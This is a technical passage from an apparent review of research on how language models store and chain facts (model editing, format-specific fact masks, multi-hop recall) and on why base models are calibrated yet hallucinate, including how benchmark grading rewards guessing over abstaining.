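Geva and colleagues suggested in 2021 that MLP blocks work as memories, in which a "key" vector retrieves a "value" vector. In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for the keys and values of particular facts. As Budding recounts, they corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. MLP blocks in the middle layers turned out to be important.

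Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one such block. Let k be the key that the block receives at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower", and v* a value that leads the model to say "Rome". A simplified version of the edit changes the block's matrix W to

W′ = W + (v* − W k) kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, as intended. Any other key q now gives

W′ q = W q + (v* − W k) (k · q) / (k · k)

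If q is nearly at right angles to k, the last term is small and the output hardly changes. The full method also adjusts for how keys are distributed in ordinary text. The result is the outer-product memory from the theory of lookup tables, with one entry overwritten. The edit should carry over to a rephrased question about the tower, because that question produces a key close to k, but it won't affect a question that never produces such a key at that layer.

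Meng and colleagues' edits mostly carried over to rephrased questions and mostly spared unrelated facts. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of a causal common factor. However, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits worked about as well elsewhere in the model as they did where tracing had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the original fact was stored where the edit was made, since the edit may override what the rest of the model supplies.

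### Facts that follow from an edited fact

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it follows that the tower is in Italy and that visitors should learn some Italian. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. A model with a single store of knowledge should get them right after one edit.

When one fact in a model is edited, the model mostly doesn't update the facts that depend on it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that ROME and similar editing methods score below 50% on average in tests of these ripple effects. They do particularly badly on logical consequences and on questions that chain the edited fact with another. Larger models do better. Edits to facts about famous entities are more likely to produce logical errors, which the survey attributes to models' stronger prior knowledge of those entities. If training stores a famous fact in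 more separate places, editing one of them would also leave more of the others unchanged.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a standard test, RippleEdits, to 100 edits about popular entities in diffusion models. Many of the edits failed because the entities' names had several tokens. Where both the original editing method and a corrected version succeeded, accuracy on logical consequences was 33% for one model (nine facts) and 50% for the other (eight facts). These samples are so small that they give only weak evidence that edits still don't reliably carry over to logical consequences.

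A model can fail to connect a new fact to related facts it already knows, however it learned the new fact. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns of a newly elected president and already knows whom that person married, but can't name the president's spouse. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses chains of logical rules to extend each edit to related facts. If such a method works, the model's answers become more consistent, but the links between the facts may have come from the rules and not from the model.

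Failed ripples, where an edit does not change the model's answers about related facts, are also ambiguous. The edit inserts something the model never learned in training, so the insertion itself may be the cause. Experiments on facts learned through ordinary training avoid this problem.

### One fact in six formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model that learns a fact in one format also learns it in others. They tested OLMo-3-7B at 105 points in training, using the intermediate versions its developers publish. The test used 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations: capitals, official languages, landmarks' countries, companies' headquarters and musicians' instruments. Each fact appeared in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

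| Format | Example | Facts that appeared on time |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | Complete the missing word: The capital city of France is ___ | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? (two options) | 41.9% |
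| Verification | True or false: The capital city of France is Paris | 65.3% |

A fact counted as present in a format once the model gave the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after adjusting for guessing. A format counted as available once at least a quarter of the facts were present in it. With a single store, a fact f should appear in format t no later than

max(first appearance of f in any other format, point at which t becomes available)

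Suppose the model can answer the open question about France at point 30 and starts to handle multiple choice at point 40. It should then be able to pick out Paris by point 40, and the fact counts as late if it can't.

The 230 facts and six formats make 1,380 pairs. The team left out 349 that could not test the prediction, for instance because the format was the first in which the fact appeared. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs, the fact did not appear on time. The rate was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. When the team changed the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8, the rate stayed near 50% for the smaller model. For the larger model, it fell to 33.5% at 0.8, with fewer pairs left to test.

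Some of these failures are compatible with a single store. Picking Paris out of four cities takes less knowledge than producing the name, so one weak record might be enough for multiple choice but not for completion. The results partly fit this explanation. When the model could already recognise a fact in one of the choice or verification formats, the fact appeared on time in formats other than verification in only 3–42% of cases. When the model could already produce the fact, the range was 40–90%. But difficulty doesn't explain all the failures, because even facts that the model could complete in plain text, the format with the lowest rate in the table, appeared on time in the other formats in only 62–94% of cases.

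Elhelo and colleagues also ran a statistical test. They split the log-probability of the right answer into separate contributions:

log p = average + fact + format + interaction + noise

They argue that if each fact had one record that served every format equally, the interaction between fact and format would be zero. It differed from zero at every point in training and explained 23% of the variance in the final model, compared with 35% for the fact on its own. This test is not decisive, because probabilities can't go above 1, so a single record can also produce an interaction. Suppose a stronger record raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.98 in an easy format and from 0.02 to 0.5 in a hard one. The probability has roughly doubled in the easy format and grown 25-fold in the hard one, which counts as an interaction even though the same record produced both changes.

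### Disabling a fact for one task

The stronger evidence comes from disabling parts of trained models. Elhelo and colleagues tested two OLMo 2 models and two Gemma 2 models, using only facts that each model recalled reliably in every format. They dropped the plain completion format because it doesn't suit chat-tuned models, and for some relations they added two-hop questions that used the fact as the first or second step.

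For each combination of a fact and a task, they trained a mask, a list of attention heads and MLP neurons to switch off. The training rewarded four properties at once:

- Necessity: without these components, the right answer falls to the level of guessing.
- Sufficiency: if placeholder letters replace "France" in the prompt, copying in these components' activations from the intact prompt brings "Paris" back.
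- Specificity: the same fact in other tasks, and other facts in the same task, stay as they were.
- Sparsity: the mask contains as few components as possible.

Each mask was trained on five wordings and tested on two others. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, the masks reduced accuracy on their targets by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Copying activations into the disguised prompts recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. Results were similar for the other models and relations, although the drops in the largest model ranged more widely, from 10% to 93%.

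Yavuz's 12 neurons would fail this test, because zeroing them affected every capital question. The masks for different tasks also shared almost no components. This was partly because the team excluded components used in one mask from the next, but the masks still had almost no overlap when the team removed this rule.

These results rule out the strict single-store reading for the facts tested. Disabling a few components stopped the model from answering "French" to the open question about France, but left its answer to the multiple-choice question and its knowledge of other countries' languages intact. This could not happen if every task drew on one record and the rest of the processing were the same for all facts. The results also show that changing or deleting a fact in one format may leave it available in another.

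These results don't show that the tasks share no components. The training penalised any mask that damaged other tasks, which steered the search away from shared components. A model might have a common record of a fact as well as task-specific ones, and this search would find only the task-specific ones. The recovery test has a similar limit, since copied activations can contain an answer that other components computed. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that task format organises storage "at least in part", and they leave open how many sets of components encode each fact.

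The masks worked on wordings they were not trained on, which is evidence that different wordings of one task share what Davies calls a causal common factor. The masks are also evidence against a single common factor for all tasks. Budding's case rested on edits that carried over to rephrased questions, but edits would carry over in much the same way in a model that stores a separate copy of each fact for each task.

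### What the tasks still share

To measure the overlap that remains, Elhelo and colleagues gave each mask an entanglement score. It averages three numbers: the share of the target's accuracy that survives, the damage to other facts in the same task, and the damage to the same fact in other tasks. If a mask removes 70% of the accuracy on its target and does 3% and 6% damage elsewhere, its score is

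(0.30 + 0.03 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.13

A score of 0 would mean complete separation. The average was 0.21 for tasks in which the model chooses or judges, and 0.11 for tasks in which it produces an answer. Verification scored highest, at 0.25. Judging whether a statement is true seems to share components with other tasks. This may matter for confidence, since deciding whether an answer is right is a similar task.

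Facts used in the second hop of a two-hop question had the lowest score, 0.08. The models trained on invented facts likewise seemed to need separate records for the second hop.

When a model reasons in writing, it draws on several of these encodings. In a test of Gemma-2-9B on the countries of landmarks, disabling a fact for one task cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned in writing first. Disabling the encoding from whichever other task did the most damage cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for answers with reasoning. A plausible explanation is that written reasoning lets the model restate the question in a different format and so reach a different encoding, which would compensate for the lack of a single shared encoding but leave the separate ones in place.

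### From Dallas to Austin

Direct questions test one edge at a time, so they don't show whether a model follows two edges in a row. In the best-known test of this on a commercial model, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin".

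The researchers first built a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how they influenced each other and the output. The researchers grouped related features by hand, such as those that respond to Texas, and the graph suggested two steps: "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

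An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the team checked it by suppressing groups of features in the original:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model then gave the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
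- Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that were not capitals.

They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The state representation that the model formed from Oakland therefore also worked in a question about Dallas, as expected if the second step starts from the state, regardless of the city. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

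The attribution graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. The example was selected from the successful cases, and the method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It shows that two-step recall happens in a large model, but not how often it happens.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found something similar in Gemma-2-27B with a larger set of questions. The prompts were lists of examples such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," from which the model has to infer that it should give the capital of each place's country. In other prompts, the answer was the country's telephone code. The researchers copied the output of two attention heads from a telephone-code prompt about a university into a capital prompt about a city. The capital of the university's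 country, which had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands, then rose into the model's top ten candidates at least 73% of the time and to first place more than 40% of the time. Those two heads therefore carry the country in a form the model can use for both kinds of question. A 2-billion-parameter model had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism.

These results are compatible with those of Elhelo and colleagues if questions about the same thing share activations more than they share weights. The activation that represents Canada can be much the same in many questions, like a node in a graph, while the weights hold several records of the fact that its capital is Ottawa.

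A swap can succeed without identifying the only place that matters. Yavuz also studied two-hop questions in three small models, using chains such as one from *The Lion King* through Simba to the villain Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the question about the main character made the models prefer Simba to Scar, and the method worked in 28 of 32 chains. But in 17 of those 28, at least two non-overlapping groups of the 12 neurons could each change the preference alone. Activations copied from unrelated chains also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

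### Answers without the bridge entity

For some questions, models seem to rely mainly on the shortcut. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) collected 18 kinds of two-step task, including factual questions, arithmetic and translation. They used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B to look for the intermediate result in cases where the model answered correctly.

When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite became readable in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared there. In 82% of questions, the intermediate result was either clearly readable or almost absent. The logit lens could have missed some representations, but the team's interventions supported the same conclusion.

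The arrangement of the embeddings largely predicted which route the model took. The more accurately a simple map could predict the output vector of the final answer from the subject's input embedding, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result. Across tasks, the map's accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in that trace. In graph terms, the model appears to have an extra edge from the film to the year. Both routes could give correct answers, and the model's accuracy was only weakly related to which one it used.

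Questions that rule out a direct edge between subject and answer give a better idea of how well models chain facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. When the bridge entity, which links the two facts, was a country, the best models chained 80% of the facts they knew. When it was a year, as in a question about the host of the Olympics in the year an actor was born, they chained 5%. A model may have a good general procedure for chaining facts through some kinds of node and hardly any for others.

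Models may also take the steps out of order on longer questions. If a model follows a chain one edge at a time, each bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the entities after it. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions of two to four hops by copying activations into a second prompt that makes the model write out what they contain. Two-hop questions showed the expected order. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the question in layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name only in layer 5.6.

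Their explanation is that early layers recall many entities associated with the words of the question, including possible answers, and later attention layers pick one out. If so, following the graph's edges step by step would be only one of several patterns. As with the layer-by-layer graphs, the second run can add associations, though filtering out the noisiest outputs did not change the overall findings. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier intervention consistent with this explanation, in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the fact needed for the first hop.

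### Two-hop questions in the newest models

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by current standards, and newer models are better at chaining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt wrote questions that are hard to answer by association, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

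| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The two newer models had a little help, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave them more computation before they had to answer. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops. (Its reasoning can't be switched off entirely, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong.)

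Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models in October 2026 with reasoning switched off. Their questions chained facts from Wikidata, and they used only chains in which the model had answered each individual fact correctly. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. These models can therefore follow chains of this length, but they often fail to combine facts they have to retrieve from their own weights.

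OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further in multi-hop reasoning. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with no reasoning before the answer. One question asked the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions added a step by describing Belgrade instead of naming it.

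| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This test is small and informal, but all four versions have the same answer, so a lucky guess or a bias towards one element would help equally with each. Astra's accuracy instead fell as the chain grew, as one would expect if the model had to work through the links.

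A model that succeeds on long chains of facts could be reusing a single record of each fact or storing copies of it in many layers. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to disable one link, such as the name of Belgrade's airport, and test whether the model then fails on the direct question and all the longer chains that include that link.

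## Theory of calibration: whether it requires structured knowledge

The evidence on how language models store facts is mixed. Some parts of a model behave like the nodes and edges of a graph, but many facts seem to be stored as several separate records. Some critics of language models believe that good hedging depends on a well-organised graph of facts. If they are right, storing facts this way would be a serious handicap.

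### The argument that hedging needs structure

The argument has three premises:

1. Confidence in an answer should reflect the evidence for it.
2. Much of the evidence for a fact lies in related facts.
3. A system can weigh related facts only if it represents the relations between them explicitly.

It follows that a system without explicit relations can't tell how far to trust its own answers, and so can't hedge well.

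In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses an AI-written biography that called the American actor Harry Shearer British. He argues that words for entertainers often occur near the word "British", and that language models work from such patterns because they lack a "database of records" and a model of the world. A system with records could have linked Shearer to his birthplace, Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to the United States, which would have given it a reason to doubt "British", however well the word fitted the sentence. This is the best case for the argument, because only the related facts reveal the error.

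Many advocates of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, hold similar views. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) holds that artificial general intelligence will require systems that never hallucinate and can handle new kinds of data without many new labelled examples. An article from City St George's, a university in London, proposes teaching systems rules such as "if a = b and b = c then a = c", and predicts that such systems should never hallucinate.

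In a related criticism, Freedman and Toni (2025) hold in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* that an agent that breaks the axioms of probability cannot produce robust uncertainty estimates. They found that language models often break these axioms, even with techniques designed to improve uncertainty estimates.

### A table without relations and a graph without doubt

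Calibration, as defined for single answers, requires none of this. Imagine a system that has no record of how things are related, only a tally of how often its answers to each type of question have been right:

| Type of question | Right answers so far | Confidence in the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 96 of 100 | 0.96 |
| Headquarters of a company | 70 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Birthday of a local official | 2 of 100 | 0.02 |

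If future questions resemble past ones, these confidences are calibrated to within sampling error (about 0.05 for the middle row). The table also has a high AUROC across the 300 questions, 0.92, because most of the right answers are about capitals and most of the wrong ones are about birthdays. Within each row, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A high AUROC on a mixed set of questions may therefore reflect only which types of question are hard.

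If a knowledge graph has 1,000 facts and 850 are true, a program can follow its relations in any direction, but a plain graph stores every fact as certain. Its expected calibration error is therefore |0.85 − 1| = 0.15. Attaching a confidence of 0.85 to every edge would reduce the error to zero. Someone would have to check a sample of the facts to find that number, because it can't be derived from the relations alone.

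Structure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for calibration on single answers. The first premise is stronger than calibration requires, because confidence only has to match a success rate, and one can count successes without knowing the evidence behind each answer. The third premise is also doubtful, since a neural network might weigh many related clues without explicitly recording how they are related.

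Marcus could fairly reply that a system that gives every answer about a company a confidence of 0.70 isn't hedging well. But that objection is about discrimination, and it doesn't explain why a language model would be calibrated at all.

### How training on text produces calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models are calibrated even though language models don't contain a table of success rates.

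They first group answers by meaning. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "Rome" with 0.2 and "It's Rome" with 0.1. None of these numbers is its confidence in Paris. A function B therefore assigns each possible response z to a class, such as all the responses that mean Paris, and the confidence in class k is the total probability of its wordings:

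confidence(k) = Σ p(z), over all responses z with B(z) = k

Here the top answer is Paris, with a confidence of 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if the confidences computed this way for its top answers are calibrated across a set of questions.

The next step links calibration to the training loss. Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on questions with a confidence of 0.7, the top answer is right only 60% of the time. One could adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by e^τ, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The average loss on these questions would change by

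−0.6 τ + log(0.7 e^τ + 0.3)

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss. The best value is about −0.44, which brings the confidence down to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. If the answers had been right 70% of the time, the slope would have been zero and no value of τ would have lowered the loss.

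Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with τ depending only on the model's confidence, would reduce its loss. They call this condition local loss optimality. It is a modest requirement because a model can meet it and still be wrong about most questions.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training gets this far. The team assumes that pretraining doesn't miss improvements that are easy for the model to learn, and then asks when this one is easy. The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time, so to become less confident in Paris, it has to change the probabilities of its very first token. The correct change multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

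1 + (e^τ − 1) g

and then rescales. Here g is the probability that the answer will turn out to mean Paris if the model writes that token. With τ = −0.44, the factor is 0.64 for "Paris", where g is 1, and 1 for "Rome", where g is 0. For "It's", which leads to Paris three times out of four, it is 0.73.

The model therefore has to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. The team also proves that if the model can do this, the adjustment needs only a small extra circuit. They conclude that a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions where it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers.

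This condition doesn't involve relations between facts, or even which answers are true. A model might meet it by learning that its answers about obscure capitals tend to be spread over several cities. However, only the link between calibration and loss has been fully proved. For the other steps, only weaker claims have been proved, so the case for the whole mechanism depends on experiments.

### Tests on base and tuned models

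Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The questions came from two factual and two mathematical sets.

| Model and style of answer | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, answering in a word or a sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
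| Base model, reasoning in writing first (mathematics only) | No | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, any style | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error had no correlation with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Small models recall far fewer facts than large ones, so they should have been worse calibrated if calibration depended on a rich graph of facts. However, accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a model's facts are organised, and earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with size.

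Tuning had a large effect on calibration. The team compared the base version of Mistral-7B with two tuned versions. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which uses example conversations but keeps the log loss. The other had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the responses that raters preferred. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces earlier OpenAI data showing a similar change in GPT-4, whose confidence in multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not after it.

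A simple calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. If it gives its first choice with probability q and earns one point for each right answer, its average score is

0.6 q + 0.4 (1 − q)

This is highest at q = 1, so the reward pushes the model to give its first choice every time. Its confidence is then 1, but its accuracy is still 0.6. Under the log loss, the best value of q would be 0.6.

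Tuning uses much less data than pretraining and probably leaves most of the stored facts unchanged. If so, changing the training objective can make a model lose its calibration while it keeps whatever graph it has.

Written reasoning made the base models underconfident on grade-school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right but accounted for much less than 100% of the samples. A model usually can't predict the result of a calculation before doing it, so the theory's condition fails. When the same models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, they were calibrated on mathematics too. The experiments didn't test written reasoning on factual questions, so it is unclear whether models that chain facts in writing also become underconfident.

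The researchers also tested the condition itself by training a small add-on for each of five base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers straight from a mathematics question. The less accurate the add-on's predictions were, the worse the model's calibration tended to be. Calibration was poor for the models that reasoned in writing and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

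The same explanation fits image classifiers, many of which are overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who keep training for accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise. Language model developers watch the loss and usually stop earlier.

### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Base models are well calibrated, but they also hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that the two go together. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it can be calibrated by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. But if it samples its answer from those probabilities, it still names one date, which is almost certainly wrong.

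Their general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Any base model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The test is a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The team proves that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

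The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements are above the threshold and how often statements from the training distribution are.

In a simple example, a model has learned the birthdays of 500 out of 1,000 people. For each of the other 500, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. The true statements about those 500 fall just below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly rejects them. These statements make up a quarter of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.25. Since δ is 0 and |V|/|E| is 1/364, the error rate must be at least 0.497. The actual error rate is 0.499, because the model is wrong 364 times out of 365 about half of the people.

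The theorem's δ concerns how well a model reproduces the distribution of text, so the theorem doesn't imply that systems calibrated in the ordinary sense have to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and its δ is large because it doesn't write like its training text. Its confidence in its answers would still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, since it is certain of them and always right.

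The same example makes the neurosymbolic goal of never hallucinating look easier to reach, because a system can reach it by declining to answer most questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the research, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

### Facts that appear once

How often we should expect a base model to be wrong depends on how many facts it never saw in training. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday is mentioned only once, then roughly a fifth of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday was never mentioned.

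Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. With N training statements, a share s of which appear once, a model's error rate on birthdays is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 log N) / √N − δ

If s is 20%, the formula implies that a calibrated base model should hallucinate on at least about 19% of birthdays when the training data contains a billion statements, but only 8% when it contains a million. The usual summary, that the minimum is s itself, is therefore nearly right only for very large amounts of data. The bound holds even if the training text is free of errors and includes many examples of "I don't know". Nearly all capitals appear many times, so for them s is close to 0 and the bound doesn't imply any hallucination.

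The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so each answer is random and independent of the others. The second premise of the argument for structure fails for such facts, because related facts contain no evidence about them. Knowing an official's employer, home town and spouse doesn't help to work out the official's birthday, so a graph has no advantage over a plain list. A system does need to detect that it has no record of the birthday, but it can do that by checking a single entry.

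Other hallucinations are harder to explain this way. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, in reference lists, CVs and publishers' pages, so few of them should be one-off facts. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the work, suggests that a poor internal representation could be to blame, and accepts that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. This supports Marcus's point about records, but that point concerns accuracy, and a database can make fewer mistakes without indicating which of its entries are likely to be wrong.

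### Grading that rewards guessing

A base model's probabilities may reflect its uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage an assistant built on it from saying "I don't know" when those probabilities are low. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always gives a better average score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team reviewed used this kind of grading. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so the incentive also affects training.

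The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes many fewer errors because it often abstains.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

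p − L (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of L = 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into the question so that a model can adjust to the stakes.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models, along with a simple check for hallucinations. The model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The scores below are averages per question.

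| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but under ordinary grading it also lowered every model's score, which would discourage a developer from using it. When the prompt stated a penalty for errors, the check raised every score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to refuse every question. They were badly overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty.

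The check compares two answers to the same question, so it doesn't use any relations between facts. Much of the bad hedging that critics attribute to a missing world model could therefore have a simpler cause, and partly a simpler remedy. But incentives explain only whether a model acts on its confidence. If its confidence is nearly the same for right and wrong answers, no scoring rule will enable it to pick out the questions it should abstain on.

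### What remains of the argument

Relations between facts could improve discrimination. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system answers 1,000 questions about company headquarters and gets 700 right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 is calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5. The system then compares each answer with related facts, such as where the company is registered and where its chief executive works. Of the 800 answers that fit the related facts, 680 are right, and of the 200 that conflict with them, 20 are right. Giving these two groups confidences of 0.85 and 0.10 is also calibrated, but it raises the AUROC to 0.79 and lowers the average log loss for predicting whether an answer is right from 0.61 to 0.40.

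Training on text would reward a model for comparing an answer with its other facts, if it could learn to do so. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory extends to calibration on several kinds of question at once, provided the model can distinguish them. Answers that fit a model's other facts and answers that conflict with them are two such kinds, and only a model that compares facts can separate them. But how often a company appears in the training text might separate right answers from wrong ones just as well, and the confidence signals researchers have measured inside trained models could reflect either this frequency or the relations between facts.

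Relations might also help when the questions change. Suppose half the headquarters questions were about famous companies and half about obscure ones, and the system's 70% success rate averaged 95% on the first group and 45% on the second. If users then ask only about obscure companies, the table still gives 0.70, and its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.25. The theory of loss optimality covers only questions like those in training, so it doesn't rule out this error. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail, for instance, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

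Logical relations don't depend on the mix of questions. A company headquartered in Lyon is headquartered in France however many people ask about it, so a check based on that rule would remain valid after success rates had become out of date. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* claims that explicit reasoning helps with new kinds of data, and this is the most plausible version of that claim. It remains a conjecture for calibration. A valid check can still miss most errors, and a graph is likely to have the fewest facts about the companies where the system needs the most help.

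The argument is strongest for coherence, which by definition concerns several statements at once. The table gives 0.70 to any answer about headquarters, so it could give 0.70 to two different cities for the same company. The graph of 1,000 facts assigns 1 to each of its facts and can assign 0 to whatever contradicts them. These assignments obey the rules of probability if the facts don't conflict with one another, even though 150 of them are false. Coherence doesn't strictly require explicit edges, because any system that derives all its confidences from a single probability distribution over possible states of the world is coherent. But such a distribution has to contain the logical relations in some form.

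Incoherent probabilities reduce accuracy. If a model gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, its squared errors total 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever of the two is true. Giving 0.5 to both would always do better, with a total of 0.50. Training doesn't necessarily remove such errors. Nakkiran and colleagues' reasoning implies that a model should correct a fault only if the correction is easy to learn, and here the model would have to consider its confidence in one statement while judging the other. A model that stores a fact and its reverse separately, as models with the reversal curse seem to, may have no easy way to do that.

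## Confidence signals inside trained models

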